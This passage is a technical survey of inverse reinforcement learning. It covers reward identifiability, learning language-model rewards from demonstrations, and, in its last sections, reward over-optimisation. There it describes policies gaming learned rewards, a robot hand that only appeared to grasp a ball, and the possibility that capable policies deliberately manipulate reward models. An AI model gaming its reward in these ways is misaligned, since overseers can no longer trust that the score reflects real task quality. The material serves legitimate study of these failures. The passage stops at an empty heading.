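The usual test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch the result. The shaped reward would pass this test in the original two-state world. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) warns that the test is highly sensitive to the details of the environment, which often differ in deployment. The test also can't distinguish a bad reward from a failure of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

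### Assuming that the reward depends only on the state

The shaped reward gives different numbers to the two actions in A, so we could reject it if we knew that rewards depend only on the state. Fu and colleagues used this assumption to make AIRL's rewards reusable, but Cao and colleagues later found that the earlier paper's conditions were imprecise about what the actions have to do. For example, an environment with a single action can have states linked as Fu and colleagues require, but watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward.

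Cao and colleagues show that, in environments with deterministic transitions, demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. With random transitions, the same result holds if each state offers as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

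The two-state world satisfies the condition because an agent in A can go to either A or B, but a world that alternates between day and night doesn't. If $\gamma = 0.9$, we could add 9 to the reward of every daytime state and subtract 10 from every night-time state. After discounting, these changes cancel over each full day, whatever the agent does, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it prefers days to nights.

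Demonstrations can refute the state-only assumption but not confirm it. In the two-state world, a state-only reward implies that the demonstrator makes mistakes equally often in A and B, so a clear difference in mistake rates would rule it out. Equal rates would not confirm it, because the shaped reward also implies them.

Other assumptions can single out a reward that isn't the true one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation, a constraint that selects one of the rewards that fit the data. If we required "stay" to have a reward of 0 in both states, the only reward left would be the earlier one of 9 for switching in A and −9 for switching in B, which failed after the controls were swapped. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on prior assumptions about the reward's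 structure, including sparsity, which means that most rewards are zero. Sparsity wouldn't help here, because the true reward and the misleading one both have exactly two nonzero entries.

### Watching the same person in a second environment

According to Cao and colleagues, the reward function is ambiguous because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the rewards that follow. An observer can separate the two by watching people who share a reward function but have different discount factors or transitions.

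Suppose a less patient demonstrator has a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. With $\beta = 1$, the true reward predicts that this person switches in A 62% of the time. The shaped reward, which was indistinguishable from it at 0.9, predicts 92%. A second demonstrator with swapped controls in A would also expose the error, by usually pressing "stay" there.

The general theorem requires the two environments to be "value-distinguishing", which means that a reward can differ from the true one by potential shaping in both environments only if it differs by a constant. This requirement can be written as a system of linear equations, with one equation for each state and action and two unknowns for each state. It normally holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. When it does, observing both demonstrators determines the reward up to a constant.

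The environments also have to differ enough. If the second discount factor were 0.89, the two rewards would predict 70.9% and 71.9%, and telling them apart would take thousands of observed choices. It is also hard to find people who differ only in patience, and the method attributes any other difference between them to the reward.

An inferred reward can transfer to new environments even if it remains partly ambiguous. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantees this transfer.

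### Choosing the experiments

An observer who can design the environments needs surprisingly few of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a procedure for an agent that always acts optimally and has a state-only reward:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent choose in each one between staying there forever and moving to its partner. Keep the preferred state of each pair and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
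2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent.

If the agent prefers a state to a 50:50 gamble, the state's reward lies in the upper half of the range, so the next gamble offers better odds. Each experiment tests all the states at once and halves the uncertainty about each. With 1,000 states, ten experiments find the best state, at most ten more find the worst, and seven gambles then locate every other reward to within 1% of the range. Only the scale and the constant remain unknown, and neither affects optimal behaviour in any environment.

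The researchers call this degree of control unrealistic, and also consider an experimenter with a limited menu of environments, such as mazes with movable walls. For example, an agent that always walks to square $x$ may also like square $y$. The experimenter can learn when it prefers $y$ by using a maze that puts $x$ at least 11 steps away and $y$ within four. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of possible rewards. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

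In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks whichever environment will reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for transfer, with a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. They also report that the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments.

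### Repeated tasks

People usually bring the same preferences to many different tasks. A driver who is parking, for example, wants to get into the space without boxing in other cars. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) represents a person's reward in each task as the sum of a known reward for that task and an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can use their known rewards to measure the person's own reward for each state. In each state, the person chooses between staying and leaving for a reference state with a reward of 0. If she stays when the task subtracts 0.5 per step but leaves when it subtracts 0.75, her own reward for being there is between 0.5 and 0.75. Each new task can halve this interval for all the states at once, and because the task's reward has known units, the method also recovers the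 scale of her reward.

In a more realistic setting, the learner is given tasks rather than choosing them. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal is worse than the best policy by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The learner keeps a region of rewards that are still possible, acts as if the reward at its centre were correct, and cuts the region through the centre after every such mistake. With $d$ unknown reward weights, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, regardless of how many tasks there are or who chooses them.

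This doesn't guarantee that the learner ever finds the true reward. If the same task keeps coming back, the learner finds out nothing new about the reward, but copying the first demonstration is enough. On an unfamiliar task it may make a mistake, and the correction then narrows down the reward. Exact recovery can also be impossible in games when only one fixed pair of strategies is observed, so *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks instead for a reward that leads a player to approximately the same best responses.

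## In language models, does inferring a reward from demonstrations beat copying them?

In language models, training on a reward inferred from demonstrations sometimes gives a better policy than copying them, which makes the inferred reward useful even if it isn't the true one. The clearest gains so far are on reasoning tasks where the demonstrations contain only the answers. For ordinary chat responses, the results depend on the model, the data and the form of the reward, and it often helps to copy the demonstrations before training on the reward.

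### How small errors add up

Copying trains a policy only on situations that the demonstrator reached. Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state world starts in B and stays there. The recordings contain no action in A, so a policy trained to copy them has no example to follow if it enters A, and it may remain there. A learner that infers from the recordings that B is the better state, and that knows the transitions, can plan a way back.

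Suppose both learners slip out of B on one step in 1,000, and the copier then stays in A. Over 100 steps, the copier spends 4.9 steps in A on average and the planner about 0.1. Over 200 steps, the figures are 18.8 and 0.2. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the copier's time in A, because it has twice as many chances to slip and each slip lasts about twice as long.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bounds. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert's policy. If the copier disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states that the *expert* visits, then

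$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon.$$

In some tasks the loss really does grow this fast. If the learner instead has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the states that *it* visits, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. When a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first.

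Ross and colleagues get the second bound by letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adding the answers to the data and training again. This requires an expert who stays available. Inverse reinforcement learning needs only the original demonstrations, but the learner must be able to find out where its own actions lead.

### Do errors add up in text?

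The results of a language model's actions are easy to determine, but the model can't delete a token, so it may be unable to return to the text an expert would have written. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) tested how much being unable to return matters in a toy world where 10% of moves went wrong. When the agent could return to its path, an inverse reinforcement learning method that used both the demonstrations and the agent's own attempts had a success rate over 11% higher than one that used only the demonstrations. When the agent couldn't return, the difference was small enough to be noise.

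The quadratic bound may also be too pessimistic for text. It treats $\epsilon$ as fixed, but a longer demonstration contains more actions to learn from as well as more chances to slip. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses copying with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that supervised fine-tuning uses. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies. With $n$ demonstrations, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

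$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\right) \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner's distribution over whole trajectories differs from the expert's. The length of the task doesn't appear on the right side. If each response gets a single score between 0 and 1, the loss from copying therefore needn't grow with the length of the response, although this result assumes demonstrators who are more predictable than human writers.

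A language model is trained on far more text than the demonstrations contain. After an odd word or a wrong step, the text so far is probably still fairly similar to its training data, whereas a copier trained only on demonstrations can end up in a situation they never covered. Compounding errors are therefore a weaker argument against copying in text than in robotics, although they may still matter when the demonstrations are few or long.

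### Adding a penalty to copying

Wulfmeier and colleagues turned an existing inverse reinforcement learning method, IQLearn, into ordinary copying with one extra term. For each token $a$ that follows the text $s$ and produces the text $s'$, the loss is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \bigl(\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma v(s')\bigr)^2.$$

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain copying. The expression in brackets is the reward that Cao and colleagues' formula, with $\beta = 1$, assigns to a policy with state values $v$. The extra term therefore favours policies that small rewards can explain, much as Ng and Russell favoured small rewards. It also connects each token to the value of the text that follows. The network already provides $v$, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its raw next-token scores.

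This method needs no new samples, so it takes little compute. On the smallest model, one update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for copying. Generating new text would have added 443 milliseconds.

The researchers fine-tuned models from two families, T5 and PaLM 2, to summarise articles, solve school mathematics problems and translate English into German. IQLearn gave small gains in performance and larger gains in the variety of responses. On translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 32.3 to 34.6 with $\lambda$ chosen on separate validation data. Copying overfitted on this task and on small sets of summaries, so some of the gain may come from the penalty simply reducing overfitting. Including the model's own samples barely changed the translation scores, as one would expect if the model can't undo its mistakes.

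Adversarial training, as in GAIL, was harder to stabilise because a language model can end its response at any time. The model can learn to stop immediately if all rewards are negative, and it often wrote to the length limit when rewards were positive. Adding the ordinary copying loss helped.

The researchers also checked whether the inferred rewards tracked quality by comparing each response's total reward with a standard quality measure. They used a version of IQLearn trained partly on the model's own responses. The rank correlation was 0.64 for word overlap with reference summaries, 0.43 for translation scores and 0.17 for correct answers in mathematics. Rewards extracted the same way from a model trained by plain copying had correlations close to zero. The inferred reward contained useful information, but much more about whether the text resembled a reference than about whether an answer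 was right.

### Telling good text from a different author

*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that matching the demonstrator's distribution over whole responses is exactly the same as copying one token at a time if the mismatch is measured by the forward KL divergence. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the demonstrator writes, whereas reverse KL penalises it for writing things the demonstrator wouldn't. Suppose experts explain a theorem either with a proof or with an example, and a small model can't learn to do both well. Forward KL pushes it to attempt both, while reverse KL lets it settle on one.

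Reverse KL requires the probability that the demonstrator would have written the model's response, which nobody knows. A discriminator's output can serve as the reward instead, as in GAIL. But if GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a much smaller model wrote the other responses, the discriminator may learn to recognise GPT-4's formatting or the verbs it uses most, rather than good answers.

Sun and van der Schaar solve this by first fine-tuning the small model on the demonstrations. They then train the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's responses, rather than the demonstrations themselves, from the original model's responses. The two models respond in mostly the same way, so the remaining differences should mostly reflect the effects of fine-tuning. T-REX similarly ranks a learner's attempts by time. The reward favors the changes that fine-tuning made, and can pick out responses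 that take them further. It would also favor responses that exaggerate any flaw fine-tuning had introduced.

They tested the reward by generating many responses from the fine-tuned model and choosing the one with the highest score. GPT-4 preferred the chosen responses to the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones in 93% of cases on a helpfulness task with a 2-billion-parameter model, and in 68% on a harmlessness task with GPT-2. In GPT-4's direct comparisons, a reward model trained on human preferences did slightly better than the inferred reward on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness.

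These are large gains, but GPT-4 had also written the demonstrations, and choosing the best of many responses takes much more computation than writing one. The researchers didn't train a policy on the reward. That would have been a harder test, because a policy can learn to exploit the reward's errors.

### Learning reasoning from answers alone

Demonstrations often leave out the expert's reasoning, so a model that reasons before answering can't learn that reasoning by copying. In principle, one could train the model to make the expert's answer as probable as possible, but computing that probability requires summing over every line of reasoning that might lead to the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead infers a reward for answers and uses reinforcement learning to find reasoning that produces good ones.

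Their method, RARO, trains one language model in two roles:

1. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it sees this answer and the expert's, without labels, and reasons about which one the expert wrote. It may also declare a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer instead. Both earn part of a point for a tie.
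4. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and the critic also practises on stored answers from earlier in training.

In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of between 0.52 and 0.60 for declaring a tie. A critic that can't distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's would average 0.5 by guessing, so it does slightly better by declaring a tie. Without this option, the policy would receive a largely random reward once its answers were as good as the expert's.

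Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, on general math problems from the DeepMath dataset, and on poetry. Answers to the first two tasks can be checked automatically, so the researchers could also train a model on a correct reward. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct or, for poetry, the percentage of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the expert's.

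| Task and model size | Starting model | Copying answers | RARO | Training on an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none available |

Copying bare answers did not improve the two larger models on DeepMath. A fairer baseline is to copy the expert answers after the starting model has added its own reasoning to each one. With the largest model, this reached 48.6%, still well below RARO's 57.5%.

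On Countdown, RARO's model learned to propose a combination, check it and try another if it was wrong. It can't erase a bad attempt, but it can correct itself before answering, a kind of recovery that the expert answers never demonstrate. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the model trained to copy the expert answers levelled off at 40.7%.

The gain depends heavily on the critic. When the critic had to decide without reasoning first, the smallest model scored 35.9% on DeepMath, about the same as copying. In mathematics, the critic may use the expert's answer partly as an answer key, since it can call a tie whenever the model's answer matches. Poems have no correct answer to match, so the improvement in poetry is better evidence that the method works without an answer key, although GPT-5 still preferred the expert's poem three times out of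 four.

### A reward made of eight named features

RARO's reward comes from a language model's judgement, which is hard to inspect. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) infer a much simpler reward from demonstrations. Their method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a separate 27-billion-parameter language model, five are the proportions of different topics in the text, and one is the length.

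A logistic discriminator then estimates the probability that a response $y$ to prompt $x$ is a demonstration and not the policy's own work:

$$D(x, y) = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot P(\phi(x, y)) + b\bigr), \qquad r(x, y) = \log D(x, y).$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of eight features, and $P$ extends it with their squares and pairwise products, giving 44 terms in total. Only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in the reward come from comparing demonstrations with the policy's responses. Anyone can read the weights, although the products make it harder to see one feature's total effect.

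The policy trains on this reward with a KL penalty. As the policy's responses change, PARED keeps refitting the discriminator, giving half the weight to the original data and half to recent responses and the demonstrations that match them.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions. GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. One policy served both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs where its verdict changed. The table shows the percentage of remaining comparisons each trained model won.

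| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 71.9 | 85.8 | 79.0 |
| PARED alone | 75.3 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone | 75.4 | 69.3 | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then the two scores | 68.6 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1 | 91.5 | 85.8 |

PARED uses a large language model's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, which copying doesn't have, so some of its benefit could come from those judgements. The rows with the two scores control for this. Starting from the original model, maximising the average of the two scores worked as well as PARED, so the demonstrations seem to have added nothing. After fine-tuning, maximising the scores made the model worse, while PARED improved it. At that stage, the demonstrations did help to determine how much of each feature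 a good response should have.

With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone won 64.6% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone won 57.9%. This may be because a reward based on eight features takes fewer examples to learn than a whole policy, as the old argument that rewards are more concise than policies would suggest.

The ranking of the methods changes with the model and the data. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the win rate was 50.1% for fine-tuning, 51.7% for PARED alone, 61.8% for the combination and 75.9% for fine-tuning followed by the two scores. For Qwen, with different prompts and demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED alone won 71.7%, higher than the combination (66.6%) or fine-tuning (56.1%). The 85.8% is the highest win rate in these experiments and shouldn't be taken as typical.

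### What happened when length stayed in the reward

Wiliński and colleagues also fitted the discriminator once and then left it unchanged while the fine-tuned Qwen model trained on its reward. The discriminator had positive weights on length for both audiences. The Qwen model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a randomly chosen expert demonstration had only a 7.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen response from the model, even though the discriminator had learned from those demonstrations.

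Refitting the discriminator corrects this because, once the policy writes longer responses than the expert, length becomes a sign that the policy wrote the response. With refitting, responses averaged 648 tokens at the end of training, and the discriminator could barely tell the policy's responses from the expert's. The trained model beat the starting model in 85.8% of comparisons, versus 58.1% when the discriminator stayed fixed.

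Removing length from the features worked almost as well. The fine-tuned model then won 83.7% with a fixed discriminator and 84.6% with refitting, and PARED alone also won 84.6%. These figures come from a separate round of judging, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table, but copying's advantage over PARED alone appears to have depended on including length. When a method uses so few features, choosing them is a substantial part of designing the reward.

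Why PARED improved the fine-tuned model is less clear. The measured distance between the features of its responses and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, and the gap in length grew too. Both should have shrunk if PARED worked by making the responses more like the demonstrations. The judge may have favored changes that weren't in the demonstrations, such as somewhat longer answers.

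Another test supports Sun and van der Schaar's worry that the discriminator learns to recognise authors. It scored GPT-5.1's demonstrations above another model's responses 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 responses from that other model, its choice beat a random one only 58% of the time. The researchers think this is partly because the 16 responses lacked variety. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, with special instructions only for the demonstrations, the discriminator scored a demonstration higher 68% of the time.

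All the demonstrations in PARED's experiments came from language models, although its title refers to imitating humans. All the policies had 3 or 4 billion parameters. The results rely on a single language model as the judge, and the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### Inferring the reward that a trained model follows

Researchers can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator and infer a reward that would explain its behaviour. This might reveal what a model learned from feedback when its training was secret. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on models whose training reward they knew. They fine-tuned two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward.

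To infer a reward, the researchers paired non-toxic responses from the fine-tuned model with toxic ones from the model before fine-tuning. They then trained a linear layer on the original model's hidden state to score the non-toxic response in each pair higher, doubling the penalty when the toxic one scored higher. The inferred rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives the best result as 85%. New models trained on these rewards matched or beat the earlier ones on toxicity tests.

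This shows that the method can produce a usable toxicity detector, but not that it can discover an unknown goal, because the researchers chose the pairs by toxicity. A reward trained on such pairs would learn to detect toxicity even if the fine-tuned model had mainly learned something else, such as writing shorter sentences. The inferred rewards were also slightly more accurate than the classifier used to train the models, so they can't be exact copies of it. In a preliminary experiment with sentences ending in a rude or polite adjective, the rank correlation between the true and inferred rewards was only 0.40.

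A better test would hide a flaw in the training reward, such as a bonus for flattery, and give the fine-tuned model's responses to an auditor who didn't know what to look for. Even then, the auditor might find a reward that fit the behaviour but missed the flaw.

### When to infer a reward

Inferring a reward adds no information about the expert, but it can help by bringing in a restriction on what the reward may depend on, another model's judgement, or the policy's own attempts at the task. The policy's attempts are most useful when a good answer is easier to recognise than to produce, which is also how Swamy and colleagues explain the benefit of separate reward models. RARO's results fit this explanation. On Countdown, where checking an answer takes simple arithmetic, RARO scored 3 percentage points lower than training on an automatic check did. On DeepMath, where checking can be as hard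 as solving the problem, the gap was 7 to 10 points.

Copying is a good default when demonstrations are plentiful and show everything the model needs to do, because it takes little compute, is stable, and gives the policy no learned reward to exploit. The case for inferring a reward is stronger when demonstrations are scarce or omit the reasoning, or when a small model can't reproduce everything in them. Even then, copying is often a useful first step, because it improves the policy's responses enough that the discriminator can learn more than the obvious differences between them and the demonstrations.

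## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a learned reward, and do checkable rewards avoid it?

Training a policy on a learned reward usually improves its behaviour at first. With enough training, the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. A checkable reward, which a program computes with a fixed test, avoids the errors that come from fitting a model to human data. But the policy can still learn to pass the test without doing the task as intended.

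### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model is most accurate on responses like the ones it learned from. Suppose a model ranks ordinary responses perfectly but gives its highest score to one kind of nonsense, which the starting policy writes once in 1,000 responses. The model would still pick the better response in about 99.8% of random pairs, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the flaw.

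Now suppose we use the model for best-of-$n$ selection, generating $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. If any of the $n$ responses is nonsense, it is always the one kept. If the quality of ordinary responses has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and nonsense has quality −5, we get the following results.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that nonsense wins | Average quality of the winner |
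|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | −5.0 |

The average score rises in every row, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress. Reinforcement learning has the same effect in a different way. Whenever the policy happens to write the nonsense, it earns a high reward and becomes more likely to write it again.

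### Frozen reward models in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using expert demonstrations and comparisons of short clips. The reward model normally kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. To test the finished reward models, the researchers froze the one from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

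A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing one, though a finished model might be expected to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, with the predicted reward rising dramatically while the real score collapsed. A program with access to the game score made most of the comparisons in the study, so careless judging probably doesn't explain the failures.

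When the reward model is updated during training, an agent that finds a loophole soon produces clips that show the exploit. The judge marks these clips as worse, and the reward model learns to score them lower. Ibarz and colleagues still saw temporary drops in performance with this training, especially when the comparisons contained errors, but they found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. The standard recipe for language models also freezes the reward model while the policy trains.

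### The rise and fall of the true score

To measure over-optimisation precisely, researchers need to know the true quality of a policy's responses at many points during training, which would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better.

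The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using either best-of-$n$ selection or reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. Because the gold model could easily score any response, they could track the true score throughout.

They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 10 responses gives 1.4 and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. The gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

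$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly the true score rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly it bends downwards. Both values differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and that reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ with a gain of $\beta$ times that distance.

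For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ reaches its peak gain of 1 with about 150 responses. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the gain to 0.66 and takes 400 times as much computation. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell, and that score peaked higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while collecting four times as many improved it substantially.

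Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher true score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance, and the gap between predicted and true scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a much more capable policy might deliberately manipulate its reward model, in which case these curves might no longer apply.

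### Noise alone can't explain the fall

The two coefficients roughly correspond to two kinds of error. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores 2 points above average is then 1 point better than average, because the other point is noise. True quality rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues associate this kind of error with $\alpha$.

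The true score falls only if the reward model gets worse as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores well after the extra length stops being useful. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind are mostly responsible for $\beta$. Both kinds are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

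The study depends on the gold model, which is also its main limitation. The gold model is a neural network of the same type as the smaller reward models and may share some of their errors. The study treats its scores as correct even when they are mistaken, so the experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its labels but not how far those labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted that feedback perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the ball.

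### What later measurements added

DPO and similar methods over-optimise too, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. A parabola in $d$ fits about as well, so the results support the general pattern, in which quality rises and then falls, more strongly than the exact formula. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between distance and quality, but didn't stop the over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

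Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If people make $M$ comparisons and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most $K$, then the average gain in quality is at most

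$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the quality of the others, so no method can do better than picking the best of these $2pM$. Similarly, a KL limit of $K$ allows roughly as much selection as choosing from $e^K$ responses. The smaller of the two limits determines the gain.

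If $p$ is 1%, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 2.5 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 4.5. Reaching these limits takes a KL divergence of about 3 and 10, respectively. Moving the policy further can't help, and with an imperfect reward model it can do harm. Under the theory, the KL limit should therefore grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

In this theory, a reward model that scored each response at its correct average quality given the data would never cause true quality to fall. The policy's expected reward would equal its expected true quality, so both would rise or level off together. True quality falls when the reward model is confidently wrong about responses for which it has little evidence.

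Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The peak gain closely followed $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well, while formulas that grow in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ did much worse. More comparisons therefore help, but with sharply diminishing returns. They didn't use human preferences, and they simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed pool of responses instead of training a policy, so it is still unknown whether the rule holds for human preferences or for a trained policy.

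### Limits, ensembles and fresh data

The KL penalty is the most common remedy, but Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same distance from the starting policy had the same true score whether or not they were trained with the penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they note that this result may depend on the training settings. With either method, the engineer has to know roughly where the true score peaks, and the reward model's score doesn't show this.

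An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each greatly overrate 0.1% of responses, and no two overrate the same response. Averaging their scores reduces each error to a third, and using the lowest score removes it. But if all three learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will share that error and neither method will help. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste, Eisenstein and others in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of Eisenstein's paper, however, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

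Refitting the reward model on the policy's latest responses corrects errors that ensembles share, as long as the judges can recognise them. It closed the loopholes in Atari, and it also stopped the runaway response lengths that Wiliński and colleagues saw with a fixed reward inferred from demonstrations. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

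$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The last term is the improvement over a single round. Going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four, so the early rounds help most. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up across rounds, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. The first term, $\alpha d$, is unchanged, so refitting doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise.

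These remedies address different problems, so combining them makes sense. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that limiting how far a policy moves doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and that even a repaired reward fails under unlimited optimisation.

### Rewards from a fixed test

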